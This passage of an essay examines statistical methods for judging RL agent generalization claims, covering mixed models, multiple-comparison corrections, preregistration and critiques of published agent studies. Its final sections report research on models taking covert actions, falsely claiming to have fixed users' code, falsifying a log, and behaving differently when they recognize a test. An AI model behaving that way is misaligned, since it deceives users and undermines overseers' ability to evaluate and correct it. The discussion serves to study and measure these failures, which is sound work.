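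**Fit a mixed model.** A mixed model estimates the average gain and the sources of variation around it in one step. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, show that it gives nearly the same answer as a t-test in a simple design. It becomes more useful when some results are missing or when there are several sources of random variation. In the notation of R's lme4 package, a model for the gain on each task could be:

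`gain ~ 1 + (1 | environment) + (1 | environment:task) + (1 | run) + (1 | environment:run)`

The first 1 represents the average gain, and each bracket represents a source of random variation. Tau is the standard deviation for "environment", and sigma_s is the standard deviation for "run".

Teams that model raw scores instead of gains need a random slope, which lets the effect of training vary from one environment to another, but it is easy to leave out. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of search models, gives each dataset a random intercept to account for its difficulty. For a claim about RL training, an intercept alone would account for some environments being harder than others, but not for training helping more in some than in others.

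A mixed model cannot make up for a lack of environments. Suppose tau is 4 points and task noise adds error with a standard deviation of 4 points to each measured gain. With four environments, the estimate of tau will be exactly zero about 32% of the time because the four gains happen to be close together. The model then treats the environments as identical, which makes the interval far too narrow. With ten environments, this happens about 12% of the time.

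In their study of agent leaderboards, Hardy and colleagues used a Bayesian model to keep their estimates of variation from collapsing to zero. The model combines the data with prior assumptions about how large each source of variation is likely to be. The estimates are still uncertain. For a web-browsing benchmark with only two scaffolds, they estimated how similar the ranking of models is across scaffolds as 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

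On four outside benchmarks, their model's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the actual results, compared with 0.46 for rankings based on a plain average of scores. Each comparison ranked only 6 to 20 models, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

### What to report

For a claim about new environments, a results section needs five things:

- **The gain in every environment,** with the scores before and after training. With a few dozen environments or fewer, one dot per environment on a chart is enough to show any failures.
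- **The average gain and its interval,** with a note on whether the interval covers new environments, new training runs or both.
- **The estimated spread, tau.** The standard deviation of the measured gains, s, includes noise from the limited number of tasks. Subtracting the average squared standard error of the gains from s² and taking the square root gives a better estimate.
- **The prediction interval** for the next environment, from the formula given earlier.
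- **The number of environments that got worse,** and by how much.

In the invented example, the average gain is 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 15. If each gain has a standard error of 4 points, the estimate of tau is √(301 − 16), or about 17 points. The prediction interval runs from −43 to 44, and scores fell in two of the eight environments, by 22 and 30 points. The summary "IQM gain of 6 points" omits most of this information.

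Scores in individual environments also need confidence intervals, and the usual formula fails when an agent solves none or all of the tasks, because it gives a margin of zero. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which runs from 0% to 16% for an agent that solves 0 of 20 tasks. In their simulations with three attempts per configuration, the usual interval contained the true success rate 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95%.

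### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

Jordan and colleagues doubt that better statistics can make this kind of comparison reliable, and argue that rigorous benchmarking in RL often takes too much computation to be practical. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic environments, then used the results to simulate studies of different sizes. They concluded that bootstrap intervals are unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, and that finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands.

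This seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found that ten runs were enough for a good interval. But Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, which is a harder test. They also wanted to identify the best algorithm, which takes many runs when the leaders are close. Testing whether one agent improved on its base model is easier. In the same simulations, more environments reduced the uncertainty.

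They also object that a benchmark can show which algorithm did better but not why. They surveyed 144 experimental RL papers from a 2022 conference and found benchmark comparisons in 91% but experiments on how an algorithm works in only 35%. They recommend more of these experiments, using benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a controlled setting.

One experiment used a simple grid of four rooms to test whether methods that encourage exploration improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it visits often. Restarting the agent in rarely visited places improved its behaviour across much more of the grid, which its score from the usual starting point could not have shown.

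*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case, comparing ranking algorithms on a few environments to generalizing from a few samples of a biased distribution. It argues that insights into why algorithms behave differently tend to generalize better than rankings do.

The reply is that someone deciding whether to use a training method wants to know how much it usually helps and how often it does harm, and a controlled experiment in four rooms cannot estimate either. The experiment's explanation would also need to be tested in a web browser before anyone could claim that it holds there. Benchmarks have a weakness too. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) points out that researchers have done little to establish what their benchmark environments represent.

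For questions about causes, though, a controlled experiment can be much more efficient. Suppose a team suspects that its agent depends on a list of valid actions, and compares eight environments that have such a list with eight that do not. With a tau of 6 points, the standard error of the difference is 3 points, so the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 9 points. If the team instead removes the list and retests the agent in the same environments, as suggested earlier, the other differences between environments cancel out and the team could detect a much smaller effect.

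## Correcting for many comparisons and unreported choices

Listing the gain in every environment shows readers where an agent failed, but it also gives the team many chances to find something that looks like a success. The choices the team made before compiling the results add many more chances.

### Counting the tests in one table

Suppose a paper compares a new training method with three older ones in eight held-out environments, and reports both the success rate and the total reward. That makes 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 comparisons. If the team also looked at five checkpoints before picking one, it had 240 to choose from. With the usual 5% cutoff and no real differences between the methods, about 12 of the 240 would appear significant by chance.

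For k independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty. Comparisons in a real table share agents and tasks, so they aren't independent and the exact chance will differ. The expected count of 12 false positives is the same whether or not the tests are independent.

Many papers run no statistical tests and print the best score in each column in bold, however small its lead. If four methods are equally good, each has a 25% chance of being best in a given column, so bolding works like a test with a false-positive rate of 25% instead of 5%. Across eight unrelated columns, there is a 45% chance that one of the four will be best in at least half of them, which most readers would take for a clear win.

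### Eight p-values, corrected two ways

Suppose a team tests for a gain in each of eight environments and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The numbers here are invented:

| Environment | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Crafting game | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Card game | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Web shop | 0.027 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
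| Household | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Search | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Travel booking | 0.200 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, six of the eight gains are significant.

Holm's correction works down the table from the smallest p-value, comparing the first with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. The grid world, the crafting game and the card game pass. The web shop's 0.027 is above its limit of 0.05/5 = 0.0100, which leaves three significant gains. The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/8, so the card game would not pass. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer gains, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's.

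The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts at the bottom of the list, with the largest p-value, and moves up until a p-value is at or below its limit. The limit for position k is k × 0.05/8. The p-values for spreadsheets, travel booking and search all exceed their limits, but the household's 0.030 is below its limit of 0.0313. The household gain and the four above it therefore count as significant, including the web shop's, even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit.

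Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Benjamini–Hochberg instead keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%, which suits a team screening environments for a closer look. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way. A stricter version covers any relationship by dividing the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7, and would leave only two significant gains here.

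Corrections make real gains harder to detect. With a cutoff of 0.05/8, a team needs about 60% more tasks per environment to keep 80% power.

A team that chooses one average gain in advance as its test doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because it has only one p-value. It can still list the gain in each environment, as long as it doesn't call individual gains significant. A team can also claim without correction that the agent improved in all eight environments if all eight p-values are below 0.05, because it can't make that claim if even one p-value misses the threshold.

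Neither procedure makes up for having only one training run.

### Pulling extreme results towards the average

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, recommend partial pooling instead of the usual corrections. Their example is a programme for premature and underweight babies that ran at eight sites. Seven sites showed a significant benefit without correction, five with Bonferroni's correction and six with a procedure that controls the share of false positives. These corrections leave each site's estimate unchanged and require stronger evidence to call it significant. Partial pooling moves the estimates towards one another, on the reasoning that the other sites provide information about each site.

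For RL gains, the simplest version is:

pooled gain = average + tau² / (tau² + SE²) × (measured gain − average)

SE is the standard error of the gain in that environment. If the average gain is 5 points and tau and SE are both 4, the fraction is one half. A measured gain of 17 points becomes 11, and a loss of 3 becomes a gain of 1. With four times as many tasks, SE falls to 2 and the fraction rises to 0.8, so the gain of 17 becomes 14.6 and the loss of 3 becomes a loss of 1.4. A mixed model like the one described earlier makes this adjustment automatically.

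Researchers disagree about whether pooling removes the need for correction. Gelman and colleagues argue that a true effect is almost never exactly zero, so false positives matter less than getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. They expect pooling to reduce both errors.

*Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (Ogle, Peltier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether pooling also controls ordinary false positives. The study simulated 201,600 datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, in which some groups had identical true averages, and counted how often the model found a difference between those groups. When pooling was weak to moderate, even slightly unequal group sizes could push the chance of at least one false difference above 5%.

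This result matters to anyone who wants to list the environments where an agent improved, though it doesn't refute Gelman and colleagues, who reject that error rate as a target. Pooling offers little protection when gains vary widely and each environment has many tasks. With a tau of 12 and an SE of 3, for example, the fraction is 0.94, so the estimates barely move. I would use Holm's correction for such a list and pooling for the best estimate of each gain.

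Pooling can also hide failures by making a real loss in one unusual environment look like a small gain. Reports should therefore show the raw gains next to the pooled ones.

Gelman later came to worry about multiple comparisons, this time because of choices that don't appear in any table. In a 2014 blog post, he called his change of mind "one of life’s horrible ironies".

### A song that makes people younger

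In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) set out to show an impossible effect using ordinary methods, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The participants and data were real, but the result came from flexibility in what to measure, when to stop collecting data and what to report.

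Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect and 20 observations per condition, and counted how often a flexible researcher would find a significant result. The last column gives a rough RL counterpart:

| Flexible choice | False-positive rate | In an RL study |
|---|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% | Choose between success rate, reward and a mix |
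| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | Add training runs if the first few are not significant |
| Decide afterwards whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% | Decide afterwards whether to adjust for task difficulty |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | Train three versions and report the comparison that worked |
| All four | 60.7% | All four |

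Testing for significance more often during data collection raises the false positive rate further. A researcher who started with 10 observations per condition, tested again after each new one, and stopped when the result was significant or each condition had 50 observations got a false positive 22% of the time. A team that adds seeds one by one until p drops below 0.05 is doing the same thing. The rates in RL will differ because they depend on the number of runs and how closely the outcomes are correlated.

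RL has many flexible choices of its own, such as whether to plot learning against episodes or steps. Patterson and colleagues describe one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode and is nearly perfect in its second, and another that reaches the goal in 100 steps the first time. The explorer seems to learn much faster when the chart counts episodes, but the difference may disappear when it counts steps. Either chart is defensible, so a team that draws both can publish the one it prefers.

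### Why a single test can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* why researchers who ran only one analysis can still have a multiple-comparisons problem. A p-value depends on how often the whole procedure would give a significant result if there were no effect. If the researchers would have run a different test on different data, that test is part of the procedure, even though they never ran it.

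Suppose a team tests its agent in equal numbers of games and websites. It sees on a chart that the change is more striking in games, so it runs one test, at the 5% level, on the games alone. It has a good explanation, which is that games reward planning. But if the websites had stood out, it would have tested those instead and explained that websites reward careful reading. If there is no true gain in either, the false-positive rate is about 10%, and it would be about 23% if the team could pick from five kinds of environment.

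Gelman and Loken do not accuse such researchers of cheating, or even of knowingly trying several analyses. They admit that it may seem unfair to criticize a paper for what its authors would have done with other data, but argue that anyone who uses p-values has to accept this reasoning. They also note that the problem is much smaller when effects are large and measurements precise, so it should matter little if an agent gains 40 points in every environment and the grading is sound.

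Cleaning the data involves similar choices. An RL team has to decide whether a crashed episode counts as a failure, how long an agent may run, and whether to accept a correct answer in the wrong format.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (April 2026) measured how much results depend on analysts' choices. For each of 100 published studies, at least five independent analysts retested one claim using the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, though 74% reached the same conclusion. 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. These analysts had no stake in the result, so the variation came from reasonable disagreement, but a team that wants a particular answer could choose whichever analysis supports it.

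### Repeating 100 psychology studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) tested how many published results hold up by repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals, using the original materials where possible and registering each plan in advance. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

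Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, objected that many replications had changed the original study's procedure. One original study asked Israelis about military service, while its replication asked Americans about a honeymoon. Using a different project, in which many laboratories repeated the same studies, they estimated that only about 65.5% of replications would succeed even if every original effect were real. They also found that replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the replication plan and 15.4% of the time when they had not.

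Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that the original researchers had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes Gilbert and colleagues listed, and that a fourth study had replicated successfully. Researchers who doubted their own findings may also have been less willing to endorse a plan, which would explain the gap without any fault in the replications. Anderson and colleagues concluded that neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic verdict was justified yet.

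Part of the argument was about how often a replication's result fell inside the original study's confidence interval, or the original result fell inside the replication's. Lakens (2016) called this rate "basically impossible to interpret".

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a newer and broader project, found a similar pattern. Of the 164 papers it covered, from 54 journals, 49.3% replicated by the usual test of significance, though the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, which tend to be partly lucky. Neither project can show how many of the failures came from flexible analysis rather than small samples, unpublished negative results or real differences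 between settings.

### Journals that accept papers before the results

Registered reports offer a more direct comparison. A journal reviews the plan for a study and commits to publishing the results before the researchers collect any data, so a negative result cannot prevent publication. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

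The main objection is that nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers often use registered reports to repeat findings they doubt, and may choose the format for riskier ideas, so some of the 52-point difference reflects the hypotheses. But good hypotheses alone cannot explain a rate of 96%, because studies with 80% power would support only about 80% of hypotheses even if every one were true.

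Machine-learning researchers have tried something similar on a small scale. Workshops at ICCV in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 invited researchers to submit proposals without results. Reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments before the researchers ran them. The workshops showed that the format is workable, but they were too small and selective to show whether it makes published results more reliable.

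### A one-page plan

Researchers can fix their choices in advance without a special journal by preregistering the study, which means filing a dated plan before they collect data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) describe AsPredicted, a preregistration website they launched. Researchers answer eight questions, including what the hypothesis is, how they will measure the outcome, which observations they will exclude and what will determine the sample size. The site then produces a one-page, time-stamped document that stays private until the researchers release it.

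An RL team could complete such a page before training starts:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Results seen so far | None from the held-out environments |
| Claim | Training in a web shop raises the average success rate across the 60 text environments on the attached list |
| Environments | 14, drawn at random from the list with a published random seed |
| Metric | Share of 100 tasks solved in each environment, one attempt per task; crashes and time-outs count as failures |
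| Comparison | The same model before training, with the same prompts and step limit |
| Checkpoint rule | The version with the best average in five development environments outside the list |
| Training runs | Three, all reported, with none added or dropped |
| Analysis | Average the three agents' gains in each environment, then one t-test on the 14 averages |
| Everything else | Labelled as exploratory |

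By the earlier calculation, 14 environments are enough to detect an average gain of 5 points if tau is 6. The t-test treats the three agents as fixed, so a claim about the training method would need a different analysis and probably more runs.

The team can still explore beyond the plan. If the agent improves only in games, the team can report this as an idea to test in new environments. If something breaks and the plan has to change, the team can add a dated note to explain the change and state whether they had already seen any results.

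A plan also works better than a simple minimum sample size. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues recommended at least 20 observations per condition, along with full disclosure of measures, conditions and exclusions. They later found 23 new studies in three journals that cited these recommendations. Most often, the studies cited only the rule of 20, and just four cited the full set. Simmons and colleagues now regret the rule. Teams could easily misuse a minimum number of environments in the same way, by citing it while choosing the environments and the metric after seeing the scores.

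### Where RL differs from psychology

An RL team with a saved agent can repeat a test overnight, whereas a psychologist repeating a study has to recruit more people. Anyone else with the agent and the code can also rerun the test and check whether a gain depends on the metric or on how the team treated time-outs.

The team can also run every reasonable analysis itself and publish the gain from each. Three metrics, two checkpoint rules and two ways of treating time-outs give 12 analyses. If the gain stays between 4 and 6 points in all 12, the choice of analysis hardly matters. If it ranges from −1 to 9, publishing a single figure would be misleading. Simmons and colleagues recommend a similar check for researchers who analyse existing data and so cannot preregister before collecting it.

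Easy reruns also give researchers more room for flexible choices. A team can try 50 variants in a week, and public code usually contains only the one that worked. Publishing the full experiment log, with every run and its settings, would show readers how many attempts the team made. Outsiders can seldom afford to repeat large training runs, so published results from those runs need advance plans at least as much as psychology results do.

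A dated plan is also weaker proof in RL, because when a test takes only an hour, a team could run it first and register the plan afterwards. With public benchmarks, the team may also know from other papers which environments suit its method. One remedy is to publish the plan and the list of environments, then draw the held-out set from it using a random number that nobody could have known at the time, such as the result of a later public lottery.

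## Judging published generalization claims

Readers of a paper can't rerun its training or redraw its environments, but they can usually work out what its design supports by answering seven questions:

1. **What is the claim?** Take the broadest sentence in the abstract and decide whether it is about named environments, the average, most environments, the next environment or rare failures.
2. **How many independent environments did the researchers test?** Tasks don't count, and close relatives count for less than one each.
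3. **How did they choose them?** A random draw from a published list is best. Check also that nobody used the environments to train or tune the agent.
4. **How many training runs did they make?** Extra checkpoints and repeated tests of one agent are not extra runs.
5. **What does the interval cover?** It may cover new tasks, new runs or new environments. If the paper gives no interval, a table of scores by environment is often enough to calculate one.
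6. **How many environments got worse,** and by how much?
7. **What is the strongest claim that these answers support?**

The answers are often in an appendix. The audit also doesn't check whether the scores are correct, so it won't detect gains that come from faulty grading, as many of the largest gains did in the study of 1,030 agent-improvement runs.

### Two explanations from four environments

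Liu and colleagues asked in January 2026 which training environments do the least harm to an agent's performance in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The four environments were the web shop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory where the agent might have to find out whether a substance conducts electricity.

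The study used three training seeds, saved a checkpoint every 15 steps and averaged the scores of the last four. Because this rule was fixed, the researchers could not pick a lucky checkpoint. But the four checkpoints in each average come from the same run, so there were three training runs, not twelve.

The original model solved almost nothing in the web shop or SciWorld, so the team prepared two starting models. One had a short period of RL in the web shop. The other learned from example episodes in SciWorld, ALFWorld and the web shop. The table shows the success rates (%) of the second model before and after RL:

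| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

With one starting model, all 12 scores in new environments fell by 2 to 8 points, while scores in the training environments rose by 20 to 61 points. With the other, four of six scores in new environments fell, three of them by at least 15 points, and two rose slightly. Xi and colleagues' agents, by contrast, mostly improved in new environments.

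The twelve losses out of twelve come from only four test environments, too few for a sign test to reach significance. The four are also related. Liu and colleagues describe SciWorld as a harder extension of ALFWorld, and in their setup all four environments give the agent a list of valid actions. The results therefore provide little evidence about environments without such a list.

Strictly speaking, none of the four environments was held out for the model in the table. It had already learned from examples in three of them, and the team chose how long to train it on those examples by checking its performance in all four. The team prepared the model this way because one that scores near zero has little score to lose, but the preparation affected the results. The prepared model lost a smaller share of its score than the other starting model in the web shop and ALFWorld, and a larger share in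 Sokoban, which the examples had left out.

The abstract makes a broader claim, that two properties of a training environment "strongly correlate" with how well the agent does elsewhere. One is the amount of information in each state, which the team measured in characters. The other is planning complexity, measured as the average number of steps per attempt, with failures counted as 50. To compare the agents, they ranked them in each test environment and added up the ranks, so a low total is good:

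| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Each correlation uses four environments. The rank correlation with good performance elsewhere is 0.4 for characters and 0.6 for steps. Four environments can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a perfect match would have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The actual p-values are 0.75 and 0.42. Detecting a true correlation of 0.6 with 80% power would take about 20 training environments.

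Liu and colleagues rely more on the two properties together. The two best training environments score fairly high on both, and the other two score low on at least one. But choosing two of the four environments at random would yield the best two one time in six, and the team looked for properties after seeing the rankings. They call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

They also trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, to test whether it had done better elsewhere only because it had learned less in training. It still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld and web-shop agents in the other environments, even though its gain in Sokoban rose from about 36 to 68 points, more than the ALFWorld agent had gained in ALFWorld.

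Their best evidence comes from a follow-up experiment that changed one of the properties directly. They added irrelevant text to about half of the training episodes: extra household objects in ALFWorld, advertisements in the web shop, and unreachable rubble in Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. The table compares agents trained with and without the extra text, in percentage points:

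| Tested in | Comparisons | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 4 | +5.3 | −0.2 to +9.8 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | +4.3 | +0.7 to +8.8 |
| SciWorld | 3 | +1.4 | 0.0 to +2.5 |
| Sokoban | 4 | −0.2 | −2.8 to +2.8 |

Scores rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons and fell in three. These comparisons are much better evidence than the correlations because the agents trained on the same tasks. They are still thin evidence about environments in general. Treating the four averages as a sample gives a mean of 2.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 6.7, which includes zero. The agents may also have learned to ignore distractions, which is not quite the same as benefiting from a rich environment. The team did not run a similar experiment on planning complexity.

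The paper summarizes these results as relative improvements, some of which don't match its own scores. For the first starting model, it reports improvements of 33%, 36% and 43%, but applying its formula to the scores in the same table gives 20%, 22% and 30%. The recalculated improvements are still positive but about a third smaller.

The design supports the claim that RL in any one of these four environments usually lowered this model's scores in the other three, and that including irrelevant text in training usually reduced the drop.

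### Fifty environments from one pool

The RLVE study by Zeng and colleagues, from November 2025, has a much larger test set. The team randomly held out 50 of its 400 environments, then drew 256 of the remaining 350 for training. From those 256, they picked smaller collections of 16, 4 and 1. The collection of one contains only multiplication, and the collection of four adds division, a number game and sorting.

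Four models were trained on each collection, and for all four, larger collections led to higher accuracy on the held-out environments. The paper shows these results as curves of overall accuracy, so a reader can't count the environments where accuracy fell.

The main benefit of 50 environments is precision. Suppose the difference between two agents has a standard deviation of 7 points across environments, and both agents solve about half of the problems. With 50 problems in each of 50 environments, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends about 3.5 points either way. If the same 2,500 problems came from only four environments, it would extend about 12.

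With 50 problems per environment, though, the difference between two agents in one environment has a standard error of up to 10 points, so even a full table of per-environment results could reveal only large losses.

The random draw also means that nobody picked the 50 to suit the method. It did not keep relatives apart. Judging by their names, at least six held-out environments have a close relative in the training set:

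| Held out | In the training set |
|---|---|
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| DoubleStackSorting | SingleStackSorting |
| SubsetSumSequence | SubsetSum |
| SubgraphIsomorphism | GraphIsomorphism |
| MinimumSpanningTree | MinimumWeightedSpanningTree |

A larger training collection is more likely to include an environment similar to any given test environment, which could explain part of the improvement. The team could check this without more training by reporting separate results for held-out environments that closely resemble a training environment and those that don't.

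The held-out environments are also related. For example, three of them involve sums over the number of divisors. The paper describes six typical sources of environments, including programming competitions and logic puzzles. If the 50 fell evenly into six families with a correlation of 0.3, they would give about as much evidence as 16 independent ones, which is still far more than four.

RLVE's 400 environments all share one interface, so under a strict reading of Zhang and colleagues' definition, they could be 400 kinds of task in one environment. I would count them separately for a claim about reasoning problems with checkable answers, but as roughly one environment for a claim about agents that shop, browse or operate software.

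The number of training runs is a bigger weakness. Each run took roughly 350 to 1,500 GPU hours, and Zeng and colleagues mention no repeats. The agreement between four models is somewhat reassuring, but the models are not fully independent, since ProRL was made by training R1-Distill further.

All four models also used the same training collections. The claim that more training environments help is about collections in general, but the study has only one of each size. Multiplication may just be a poor environment to learn from. The choice of environments matters less for the largest collection, because two random draws of 256 from 350 would share about 187 environments. Repeating the experiment with several different collections of 4 and 16 would show how much the choice matters.

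Zeng and colleagues also tested on six established benchmarks outside their own pool. Training ProRL on all 400 environments raised its average score by 3.4 points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.5 points and used more than three times the computing power. This result supports a claim about general reasoning better than the 50 held-out environments do, because the benchmarks come from other teams. But four of the six are mathematics tests, and each training method was run only once.

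The held-out experiment supports the claim that, for these four models and these collections, training on more of RLVE's environments raised average accuracy across the rest of the pool. It differs from Liu and colleagues' study because of both the larger number of environments and the random draw.

### Twenty-six tests for covert actions

Safety claims are often about rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The study measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, such as when an agent hides that it broke a rule.

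The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written principles before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. To make these differ from the training environments, different researchers built them independently, with different methods and for different uses.

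| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is roughly a thirtyfold reduction. OpenAI adds that rare but serious failures remained and that the models' growing ability to recognize tests may have affected the results.

The reduction in the average, 12.6 points for o3, is easy to establish. Even if the reduction varied by 15 points between evaluations, the formula for an average gain would require about 13 evaluations, half as many as the study had.

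An average of 0.4% does not show that failures are rare in every environment. If 180 environments count equally, the model could be acting covertly in 0.4% of attempts in each, or in 72% of attempts in one and never in the other 179. The second case would be a serious problem for someone who deploys the model in that one environment.

Finding such environments takes a large set. Every environment contributes to an estimate of the average, but only the bad ones reveal where the model fails, and most samples contain few of them. The table assumes that the environments are independent and that a bad one always reveals itself when tested:

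| Share of environments where the model fails | Chance that 26 environments miss them all | Chance that 180 miss them all | Environments for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 0.01% | 59 |
| 1% | 77% | 16% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 84% | 2,995 |

The 180 environments belong to 26 evaluations, so they are not fully independent. At a correlation of 0.3 within each evaluation, they would provide about as much information as 65 independent environments.

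Apollo also describes them as stress tests in "non-typical environments". They aren't a random sample of everyday use, so neither 13% nor 0.4% estimates how often the models act covertly there.

### When the model recognizes the test

The calculations in earlier sections assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in the same situation outside one, but a model that recognizes tests may behave differently during them.

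Suppose a model recognizes every test, and acts covertly in 0.4% of the situations it believes are tests and in 10% of all others. Researchers will measure a rate of about 0.4% whether they use 26 environments or 10,000. Using more environments only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Choosing environments at random doesn't help either, because any environment the researchers use becomes a test that the model recognizes.

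OpenAI and Apollo found evidence that their results are affected by models recognizing tests. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and less common when they inserted such remarks. The models also recognized tests more often after the training against covert actions, so some of the thirtyfold reduction in those actions may come from better recognition.

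The same training produced a much smaller reduction in a separate set of conversations designed to resemble real use of ChatGPT. These contain ordinary opportunities to deceive, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. The rate of deception fell by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this rate differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and it says it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller. One possible reason is that models can recognize when they are being tested.

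In a March 2026 follow-up published by OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for the origin of this behaviour in o3. They examined a stretch of RL that was meant to improve the model's abilities, came before any safety training, and included no environments about alignment. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Ordinary RL can therefore make a model harder to test for safety.

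On tests of ability, such remarks stayed at zero. This is mildly reassuring about studies like Liu and colleagues' and RLVE, which measure only whether an agent succeeds. However, on both kinds of test, o3 reasoned more about how its work might be graded or monitored.

Newer models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Li and colleagues conclude that results from an easily recognized benchmark are only conditionally valid.

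Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Metagaming matters* reports high rates of misaligned behaviour in several environments even as o3 reasoned more about oversight. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues that treats recognizing a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. Evaluators therefore have to measure the size of the bias for each model and set of tests.

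Counting a model's remarks about being tested is not enough to show how often it recognizes a test, because it may recognize one without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied. The news site Forkast reported in 2026 that Apollo found remarks about being tested in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognize fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

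The same ambiguity appears in a test of o3 that gives the model a reason to falsify a log. From the end of the RL phase to the released model, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

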